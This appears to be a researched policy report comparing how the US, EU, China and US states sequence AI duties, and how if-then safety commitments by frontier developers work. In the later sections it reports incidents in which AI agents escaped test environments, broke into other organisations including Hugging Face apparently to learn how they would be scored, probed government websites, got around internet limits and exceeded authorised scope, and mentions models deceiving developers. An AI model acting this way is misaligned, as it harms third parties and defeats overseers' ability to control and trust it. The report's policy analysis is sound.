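The task force set dates within about two months, which is quick, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". The promises also concern things companies can do now. An outside auditor with access to a company's records might have noticed that it was slow to disclose a break-in.

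The deadlines come in an awkward order, however, because companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have the minimum standards that the auditors will presumably check. The government also appoints no common auditor and prescribes no testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. One company's auditor might try to make its agents break out of a test network, while another's might only confirm that the company has a written policy against it. Both companies could then announce that they had passed an independent audit. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could solve this problem if they specify what an auditor must test.

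The advice that Lawrence and colleagues gave in 2023 is useful here too. The Accord's six signatures make clear who has made the promises, but its scope depends on what a company considers a frontier model. Nobody has said what will happen if a company has no auditor by 31 December. Gold and Talcott (2026) raised the question of enforcement in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* before the text was public, and it remains open despite the December dates.

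### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the other members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff. All four have other major jobs, and the task force has no regulatory powers of its own.

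The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that this started a 120-day period, which ends in mid-February 2027. By then the task force has to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do about them. It also asked the president's science advisers to assess three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. The companies' first deadlines come before the task force's own, so the government is asking for controls while it is still studying what they should control. This order is sensible if companies revise the controls once the reports arrive.

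The task force's most practical project, led by Michael, is a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the task force's first case, in which an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". But the White House account of the first meeting, in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, mentions no discussion of new laws or rules, so their warning apparently carried no new penalty.

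On 12 November Michael described progress on national standards for reporting incidents. The members also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and other critical businesses to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. A task force can't remove that fear by itself, because companies that share information about digital threats rely on legal protection from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was due to expire in December 2026. If the act lapsed, a bank's lawyers might advise it not to report attacks, even with a good reporting form.

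Existing law may also give the Accord a little force. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might bring a case against a company that advertised an audit it never had, though probably not against one that openly left the Accord.

### What would a statute add?

The American reporting duty took 90 days to set up, and the British institute opened about six months after ministers announced the taskforce. Neither government had to define every risk first, and the institute's tests produced evidence that a longer debate could not have supplied. If Britain had waited for a frontier AI law before hiring testers, it would still have no testers. The early start also gave officials experience with models, which they will need if Parliament asks them to enforce a law.

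A statute would not make officials competent or punctual. Congress passed the AI in Government Act, and officials still missed all four of its deadlines. They needed staff, money and a president who wanted the work done. When they had all three in 2023 and 2024, they worked much faster.

Legislation is more useful for making a duty last and applying it to companies that don't want it. The yearly list of agencies' AI uses began with Trump's 2020 order. Congress wrote it into law two years later, and it continued under Biden and again under Trump. No comparable law required the developers' reports, which ended when Biden's order did. A voluntary agreement also covers only companies that choose to sign. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting in September but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super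 intelligence' accord*. Some US states have passed their own binding laws, but these can't replace a federal duty if Congress or the courts set them aside.

The Accord leaves room for a law, stating that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). A short act could require every frontier developer to hire an auditor, report serious incidents within a fixed number of days and give government testers a minimum period with each new model. The act could leave out the tests themselves, because testers have to change them as models improve. Legislators would still have to choose the number of days and decide which developers count as frontier developers, but the incident reports and the testing institutes' experience would give them better grounds for both decisions than they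 had in 2023.

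## How do laws divide early duties from later ones?

A law usually lasts longer than an executive order, but lawmakers still have to decide which duties begin first. The European Union passed one broad AI law and applies it in stages. China writes a separate rule for each use of AI once that use has spread. Several US states make the largest developers disclose their safety plans first and leave independent audits for later.

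### One European law in stages

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI, regulates others as "high-risk" and sets separate duties for general-purpose models. It entered into force in August 2024. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed some duties and added others. The table shows the resulting timetable, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives more detail.

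| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| **February 2025** | Bans on practices such as social scoring; a duty to make staff competent in using AI |
| **August 2025** | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| **August 2026** | Power to fine those developers; a duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system |
| **December 2026** | Bans on systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of real people without consent |
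| **December 2027** | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement |
| **August 2028** | Duties for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts |

The order of duties depends more on how much preparation they need than on how much harm they prevent. A ban on social scoring can start without an agreed test. But a company that sells software for screening job applications must manage the risks, use suitable data, keep records, let people oversee the system and make it accurate enough. Somebody has to work out a method for each of these duties.

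The act's duties for general-purpose models were added late but took effect before those for high-risk uses. The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 included no specific duties for these models. Legislators added a chapter on them after ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations. Developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data. Developers of the most powerful models, which the act presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. Independent experts took less than a year to write a code of practice on how to comply, and finished it three weeks before the duties began. OpenAI therefore had duties under the act more than two years before most sellers of hiring software, although legislators had those sellers in mind from the beginning.

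### Why the high-risk duties are late

The act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't specify how to measure it. Legislators left such details to CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, whose committees bring together national delegates and technical experts. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks each finished standard against the law and lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard complies with the act. A company can also comply without following a standard, but it has to show by its own methods that it meets the act's requirements.

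The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. A timeline on the Council of the EU's website shows that the deadline moved to August 2026, when the high-risk duties were to begin, and that delivery was projected for the second half of that year. Companies would have had no time to read the standards and redesign their products before the duties began.

In October 2025 the standards bodies tried to catch up by allowing drafts that did well in public consultation to skip the usual final vote, with any comments left for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. The law firm CMS reports that critics thought it weakened the principle of consensus, and that some of the drafters expected it to do serious harm.

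A month later the European Commission proposed a delay, citing missing standards and guidance and member states that had not yet appointed the authorities and assessors the act relies on. The duties would have started some months after the Commission confirmed that the standards were ready, or in December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Legislators dropped the flexible start and kept the two final dates. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for high-risk uses.

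The main argument for the delay is that it avoids waste. Without it, a small firm selling hiring software would have had to choose its own measure of accuracy in August 2026, pay lawyers to defend the choice, and perhaps redo the work when the standard arrived. In some countries, it would have had no national authority to consult. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, argues that keeping the original date would have added compliance costs out of proportion to any benefit. Older laws on discrimination and personal data also continued to protect job applicants.

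The main objection is that a high-risk system that reaches the market before the duties begin is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. The exemption also covers every later copy of the same type and model. The delay gave vendors of hiring software 16 more months to bring exempt products to market. A vendor could release a tool in November 2027 and keep selling it to private employers for years without meeting the new requirements. Software changes often, so many exemptions may not last long. But vendors have a reason not to redesign a biased tool if doing so would end its exemption.

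The Omnibus also weakens its own argument that duties must wait for standards by banning "nudification" systems, which produce fake nude images of real people. The ban began to apply less than five months after legislators signed it. It covers apps made for that purpose and, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), general image generators if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such pictures from them and their safeguards are inadequate. "Adequate" here means roughly as good as the best current practice, a test just as vague as "appropriate" accuracy. The Commission's guidelines were still a draft on the day the ban began to apply.

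Some of the postponed duties need no standard. For example, the act will require employers to tell applicants when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, which an employer can do with one sentence in a job advertisement. Legislators had good reason to delay technical duties such as the accuracy requirements, but they could have let the simpler ones start on time.

A second postponement would be harder to justify, because the dates no longer depend on the standards. Four days after the Omnibus was signed, the standards bodies adopted a standard on quality management, which took effect in October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Other pieces are still missing. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that the guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were only a draft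 in July 2026. In November the Commission published a draft form for assessing a system's effects on people's rights and is taking comments until January 2027.

### European enforcement by December 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model, restrict its availability in the EU and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). These powers began days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff at the time (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

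The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the office asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

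The inquiry then turned to the agents that had escaped from tests. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the incidents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to press reports summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). On 6 November it sent both companies a second set of questions, asking how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained the new questions in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the companies had filed the incident reports that the act requires, but the Commission still had no overall picture, partly because the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

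The act may not apply to these incidents, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) pointed out. It exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and the agents escaped during tests. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepts that the rules don't apply inside a test, but says they do once a model gets out and affects the EU market. Sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* argue instead that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. No court has ruled on either reading. The official's reading is quite a stretch, since neither company was offering the escaped agents to customers.

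Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the replies to their questions. After four months the Commission had announced no fine and had not restricted any model. That is a slow start given how serious the incidents were, though a fine based on a weak legal argument could be overturned in court and leave the office with less authority.

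In an open letter, three campaign groups, several researchers and two members of the European Parliament asked for faster escalation, up to fines and removal from the market. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they also pointed out that the act's most demanding duties rely on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, such as how much computing power a model used. The EU has 36 evaluators, so this will be difficult.

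The Omnibus also gave the AI Office more power over most AI systems that a company builds on its own models, as OpenAI builds ChatGPT. Officials may now enter business premises in the EU, copy records and order the company to give them access to the system. On 2 December, the day the nudification ban began, the Commission used a separate law on online platforms to ask Google, Apple and Meta how they keep such apps and images off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

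### One rule at a time in China

China has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has issued a series of narrower rules, usually together with other ministries. Each new rule borrows from the earlier ones.

| In force | Subject | Reused | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| **March 2022** | Recommendation algorithms | Security assessments for influential online services | A registry of algorithms; a way to switch off personalised recommendations |
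| **January 2023** | Synthetic media | Registry and assessments | Labels on realistic synthetic content |
| **August 2023** | Generative AI | Registry, assessments and labels | Duties on training data and outputs |
| **September 2025** | Labelling | Labels | Hidden labels in a file's data; checks by platforms |
| **July 2026** | Human-like interaction services | Security assessments | Safeguards against emotional dependence |

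The 2022 rule required any company whose recommendations could shape public opinion to file a description of its algorithm and an assessment of its own security. When chatbots arrived, officials already had the forms, the staff and some experience judging the filings. They required chatbot companies to file too, and by the end of 2024 they had registered 302 generative AI services.

Officials also corrected the generative AI rule quickly. Their April 2023 draft would have made providers ensure that their training data was true and accurate, which nobody can do for text collected from the internet. In the final version, three months later, they asked for effective measures to improve the data's accuracy, and they exempted research and systems not offered to the public. Under a technical document from February 2024, companies had to test a chatbot with at least 1,000 questions drawn from a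 larger bank, and at least 90% of its answers had to be acceptable.

The labelling rule avoided the EU's problem with standards. The regulator published it in March 2025 together with a compulsory national standard that specified where labels go and what they contain, and both took effect on 1 September. This was easier than writing standards for all high-risk AI because the rule covered one narrow subject and the government controlled both texts.

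Much of China's speed comes from its political system, in which the regulator can issue a binding rule without a legislative vote and companies have little chance of challenging it in court. Censorship is also a central purpose of the generative AI rule, which requires content to uphold "core socialist values", and the tests penalise politically forbidden answers. A democracy could copy the registry and the narrow scope of each rule without these features, but it would have to move more slowly.

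Writing rules for each use also delays the rules for new uses. Companion chatbots, which act as friends or romantic partners, were popular in China well before July 2026. The general rule on generative AI already covered what they could say, but it was not designed for lonely users who talk to them all night. A draft of the new rule, published in December 2025, would have required services to remind users to take a break after two hours and to bring in a human when a user spoke of suicide.

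China's plans for a general AI law have stalled. The State Council, the country's cabinet, put an AI law on its legislative programme in 2023 and again in 2024, and scholars circulated drafts, but the 2025 programme omitted it. That October, legislators instead added a short article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article, in force since January 2026, supports AI research and calls for better monitoring of risks, but leaves the details to later rules.

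China addressed severe risks from frontier models late, and through guidance that does not bind companies. A national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. A second version a year later paid more attention to loss of human control and to the risk that AI could help people develop weapons. China had regulated recommendation feeds two and a half years before the first version appeared.

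### Disclosure before audits in US states

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

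SB 53 doesn't require anyone outside the company to check the plan, although the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required yearly independent audits. A company can therefore comply by writing a weak plan and following it. Publishing the plans still has some use, because journalists and competitors can compare them, and if a later law requires audits, auditors will have written commitments to check.

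New York's RAISE Act, whose main duties begin in January 2027, closely follows California's law but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by adding independent audits after the disclosure duties. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Utah state representative Doug Fiefia withdrew a similar disclosure bill in 2026 and plans to bring it back.

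Governments have sometimes used the opposite order for hiring software, requiring audits first. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to commission an independent bias audit before using an automated hiring tool, and to publish a summary. Few employers seem to have done so. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. The law covers only tools that largely replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do, so a missing report may be legal. The audits would probably have covered more applicants if the city had first made every employer disclose which tools it used.

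Colorado's attempt to regulate hiring and other important decisions with one broad law went much like the EU's. The state passed the law in 2024 and postponed it before it took effect. After xAI and the US Justice Department sued, the legislature replaced it in May 2026 with a law based mainly on notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center's complaint that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

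### Will federal law override the states?

Congress can preempt, or override, state laws, and technology companies want it to do so for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and barred states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that laws like Colorado's are invalid where they conflict with federal regulation. Neither the order nor the statement is a statute, and neither can repeal a state law by itself.

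The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the June draft would have overridden state laws for three years. The version introduced in July covered developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still regulate those who use AI, including employers.

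That text would have been particularly hard on states that put disclosure first. A state that passes a disclosure law now and plans an audit law for later gives Congress time to intervene before the audit law passes. If Congress did, the state would keep companies' written plans but might never be allowed to send anyone to check them.

In November Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, under which more protective state laws would survive. This rule is easy to apply when laws differ in one respect. If the federal act allowed 15 days for incident reports, New York's 72-hour deadline would stand. The rule is harder to apply when a state demands stricter audits but defines incidents more narrowly, because somebody must decide whether to compare the laws clause by clause or as a whole. Trahan's office has published only a summary, which leaves that question open.

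The industry argues that companies can't follow 50 different rulebooks. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, cited laws that require a website to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data it can use to do so. His association estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions, and nearly all of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The complaint about conflicting rules is more convincing for small companies that serve customers in many states than for the few developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, who can afford lawyers and face fairly similar laws in California and New York.

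Fiefia, a Republican, would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks and leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. He objected to the three-year override because "three years is a lifetime in AI". In November, the National Governors Association recommended a similar division with bipartisan support, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Democrats won both chambers in that month's elections, which makes a broad override less likely. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expect that the states may still move faster than Congress.

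### A hiring tool and a frontier model

The table compares when two products first faced a binding duty specific to AI or algorithms. It leaves out general laws on discrimination and personal data, which applied earlier in all three places.

| | EU | China | US states and cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hiring tool: first duty** | February 2025 (no reading of candidates' emotions; competent staff) | March 2022 (recruitment platforms that rank jobs or people) | January 2020 (Illinois: consent before AI analyses a video interview) |
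| **Hiring tool: check for bias** | December 2027 | No dedicated duty | July 2023 (New York City) |
| **Frontier model: first duty** | August 2025 for new models; August 2027 for older ones | January 2023 (public chatbots) | January 2026 (California) |
| **Frontier model: severe risks** | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Guidance only, from September 2024 | January 2026 (California); January 2027 (New York) |

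The EU has the widest coverage and the largest penalties, but job applicants there wait longest for the protection that matters most to them. Suppose that in March 2027 a hiring tool marks a woman down for a career break. In Hamburg, the AI Act will not yet require anyone to have tested the tool for bias. In New York City, the employer should have had it audited within the past year and told her about it at least ten business days before using it. In Shanghai, a recruitment website that is influential enough must have registered its ranking algorithm, but the rule does not cover an employer's private software. In most of the United States, only general discrimination law would protect her, and she might never learn that software was involved.

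China's sequence of duties works best for regulating new consumer products soon after they become popular. It is weakest on dangers consumers don't see, such as a model that could help someone make a weapon. California's SB 53, by contrast, concentrates on catastrophic risks and does nothing for job applicants, although other state rules may help them.

All three orders are weak on what a model does before release, which is when the agents escaped in 2026. China's generative AI rule applies only once a service is open to the public. The EU's power over tests is in dispute. California comes closest to covering this period, because large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. But under its law, a loss of control is a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured. If an agent breaks into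 another company and copies its files, the incident may not be reportable unless the agent also deceived its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

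## Can the response to a future risk be agreed in advance?

Few AI laws cover what a model does before its release, so the main rules for that period are the ones companies write for themselves. Many are if-then commitments, which are promises to take a specified measure if a model shows a specified ability or a specified event occurs. These can appeal to people who disagree about the danger, because those who expect hazardous models soon will also expect safeguards soon, and those who think such models will never arrive are agreeing to little more than regular tests. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 showed how much of the response companies had settled beforehand.

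### How an if-then commitment works

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons, and it breaks down into five steps:

1. The developer names a risk, in this case that a model could replace the expert adviser whom a would-be attacker lacks.
2. It fixes a capability threshold. A model reaches it if its advice would give someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, a chance of more than about 10% of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon.
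3. It tests its models for that ability.
4. It states the safeguards it will owe. Determined users must reliably fail to get such advice from the model, and terrorists must be very unlikely to obtain its weights.
5. It states what stops if the safeguards are missing. The developer may not release the model or even store it, so it would probably have to pause development once a model came close.

Testing is difficult because nobody can run the ideal experiment, in which volunteers would try to make a weapon. Researchers can have volunteers do similarly difficult laboratory work with a harmless substitute, but this is slow and expensive. Most developers therefore ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. A model that fails questions an expert would find easy probably can't replace the expert, but a model that passes may still be of little help in a laboratory.

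A developer also needs time to build the safeguards, so it should set an alarm level below the dangerous threshold. Suppose the threshold is a score of 80, scores rise by 5 points a month, the developer tests every four months, and the safeguards take three months to build. In the worst case, a model passes the alarm level just after a test, so the developer finds out four months later and needs three more months to build the safeguards. The score rises by 35 points in those seven months, so the alarm has to be set at 45. If scores rise twice as fast, the alarm has to be set at 10, which almost any model would exceed, so the developer must build the safeguards immediately or be ready to pause.

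Developers still have to use judgment after a model crosses a threshold. As the Frontier Model Forum describes the process, they apply safeguards, test them and then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. That decision depends partly on how people will use the model and on what other risks exist at the time, so two honest developers whose models cross the same threshold could reach different decisions.

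### Starting with imperfect rules

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that companies should adopt these rules while they are still rough and improve them with use, because mature risk management could take decades. Nuclear regulators can quantify the risk of an accident because they concentrate on failures that damage the reactor core. AI could do harm in many more ways, and nobody can study a model that replaces a weapons expert until one exists. Technology companies release unfinished products and fix them later, and he thought they could treat safety rules the same way.

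A rough commitment is useful even before it binds anyone, because testers know which ability to look for and security teams know what to build. Karnofsky would judge companies by how often they revise their rules and whether they resolve the open questions they list. He recognised that legislatures can't revise laws as easily, since every amendment may start a new political fight. He suggested that they require companies to have safety plans and audits but leave the details open, or set up expert institutes with limited powers. California's SB 53 roughly fits the first suggestion, though it doesn't require audits, and the British testing institute roughly fits the second.

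Karnofsky has a conflict of interest in judging company policies. He disclosed in the article that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He joined Anthropic himself in 2025.

The main objection is that immature thresholds give false assurance. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that safety practices for frontier AI may undermine established risk management. An organisation following the established method first decides how much risk it will accept, then estimates how likely and severe each harm is. A developer with only a capability threshold can skip that decision, so its model may pass every test without anyone having decided whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe would be tolerable.

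Developers can also pass a threshold without stopping. The LessWrong post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* asks readers to imagine what people might have promised in 2020, such as to pause if an AI model appeared to deceive its developers or pretended to share their goals. Models have since done such things or come close, and development has continued. This is a fair warning about how people get used to danger, but it doesn't prove that developers should have paused. A single odd answer in a test would have counted as "appeared to deceive", so a good commitment needs a more precise threshold.

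Karnofsky answers complaints about vagueness by saying that the realistic alternative is usually no commitment at all. He is right as long as the vague promise doesn't displace something better. It could, because a minister who can point to signed pledges has less reason to propose a law. In California, at least, the pledges seem to have helped. Legislators could require large developers to publish and follow a safety plan partly because several developers had already shown what one looked like.

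### What companies published after Seoul

The 16 companies that made safety commitments at the Seoul summit had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish their thresholds for intolerable risk. They also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

By late 2025, 12 companies had published frameworks. Ten were among the original 16, and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, had signed later. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored all 12 against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best parts of every framework would have scored only 52%. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, which covers much more than frameworks, gave no company a grade above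 C+.

Karnofsky might reply that these are the wrong standards for rules so new. That is a reasonable defence of a company that can't yet estimate the probability of a catastrophe. But it doesn't excuse the most important gap here, companies' general failure to specify the level of ability at which they would pause development. Without that level, a framework sets a condition but no clear response to it.

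### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic published the first policy of this type, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to pause training or release whenever necessary to keep its safeguards ahead of its models. The policy sorted the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter rules at each higher level.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the stricter tier, before it was sure that the model needed those safeguards. This is the best example of an if-then commitment working. But in 2023 the company had promised to define ASL-4, including the warning signs to test for, before it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that it had not done so. A spokesperson answered that the 2023 text was outdated because an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic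 later added that it did have thresholds for ASL-4, though these lacked the detailed warning signs.

The rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026 went much further. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer hold back a model for lack of safeguards if the company didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic replaced its firm promise to pause with public safety roadmaps and regular reports on the risks of its models.

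Anthropic said it made the change because tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had not followed the companies' example with rules of their own, and one company could not achieve the strictest security measures alone. It also argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told *TIME* that the change was understandable but worrying. He feared that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

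Both sides have reasonable arguments. In 2024, Karnofsky suggested that early commitments include an escape clause releasing a company if a rival without such rules was close to building a more capable model. He hoped this situation was not imminent. But when several developers have similar capabilities, such a clause applies nearly all the time, so the commitment rarely binds and gives little protection. The Seoul pledge also contained no exception for competition, so Anthropic's new policy is hard to reconcile with it.

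### From incident to disclosure

The clearest test of advance commitments came that summer, when AI agents left the environments where companies were testing or training them. The largest case was the July attack on Hugging Face. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part, apparently to learn how their evaluation would score them. The table gives the dates that OpenAI, Anthropic and press agencies reported for four sets of incidents.

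| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's models breach three organisations during evaluations** | From April 2026 | 30 July | At least three months for the earliest |
| **OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face** | 11–13 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face; full reports on 26 August | Three days for the attack, over six weeks for the full reports |
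| **OpenAI's agents probe US government websites** | Summer | By 25 September | Weeks or months |
| **An OpenAI agent in training gets around limits on its internet access** | 20 September | By 25 September | Up to five days |

The victim, not the developer, first disclosed the July attack. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reports that in the September case, the agent reached a public chatbot service and users' images leaked as a result.

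These delays include the time a company takes to notice an incident and the time it then takes to tell anyone. A legal deadline such as California's 15 days or New York's 72 hours can make companies report sooner, but it does little to help them notice incidents, and the European Commission has already complained that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. Requiring companies to keep and review records of their agents' activity would help more with incidents like those of April.

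### Which responses had companies written down?

The next table sorts the main responses by whether a published threshold called for them. "RL" stands for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

| Response | Reason | Did a published threshold require it? |
|---|---|---|
| **7 August:** OpenAI pauses internal work on GPT-6 Astra that lacks stronger controls | It can't rule out that the model has reached its "Critical" level in cybersecurity | Largely yes |
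| **18 August:** OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some RL training and keeps its largest planned run on hold | An escape during testing, and wider security concerns | No |
| **31 August:** Anthropic says it has halted outside cyber evaluations and paused riskier RL training for several weeks | Break-ins by its own models | No |
| **1–3 September:** OpenAI designates Astra Critical and restricts access to its cyber abilities | The Critical threshold | Yes |
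| **By 25 September:** OpenAI pauses other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | The escape of 20 September and other incidents | No |
| **28 September:** The press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | In tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | None that OpenAI had published |
| **November:** Anthropic delays its next large training run by at least six weeks | A decision to improve security first | No |

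OpenAI's Astra decisions show how a written threshold can help a company act early. The company first applied its "High" cybersecurity level in February, to GPT-5.3-Codex. When Astra approached the next level, Critical, OpenAI already had a list of duties for it, so it could start tightening controls in August, before it was certain of the model's abilities. *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the Critical designation on 1 September. Two days later, customers began to receive a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, while a small group of testers got the full abilities.

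The rule that allowed this was less strict than the original. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, the company could continue developing a model only if it scored "high" or below with safeguards in place, and could release it only if it scored "medium" or below. A revision in April 2025 replaced those scores with a requirement for sufficient safeguards, which applied to a Critical model during development as well as at release. OpenAI therefore had to judge whether its own safeguards for Astra were sufficient while it was waiting to sell the model.

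The remaining responses were improvised, mainly because the thresholds were based on what a model could do, while the incidents involved agents acting without permission. A model can be well below the Critical level and still break into a company's computers. The thresholds also relied on testing being safe, but the agents did their damage during tests. A commitment could cover such cases if it were triggered by an event instead of an ability. For example, a developer could promise to stop all similar tests if an agent leaves its test network, and to resume them only after an outsider has confirmed the repair.

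The improvised responses became faster. OpenAI announced its first training pause on 18 August, five weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, citing security and alignment concerns (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) described a shift of resources towards safety at the same time. In September the company took at most five days to respond. It had presumably learned from the summer, and it was also under much closer scrutiny.

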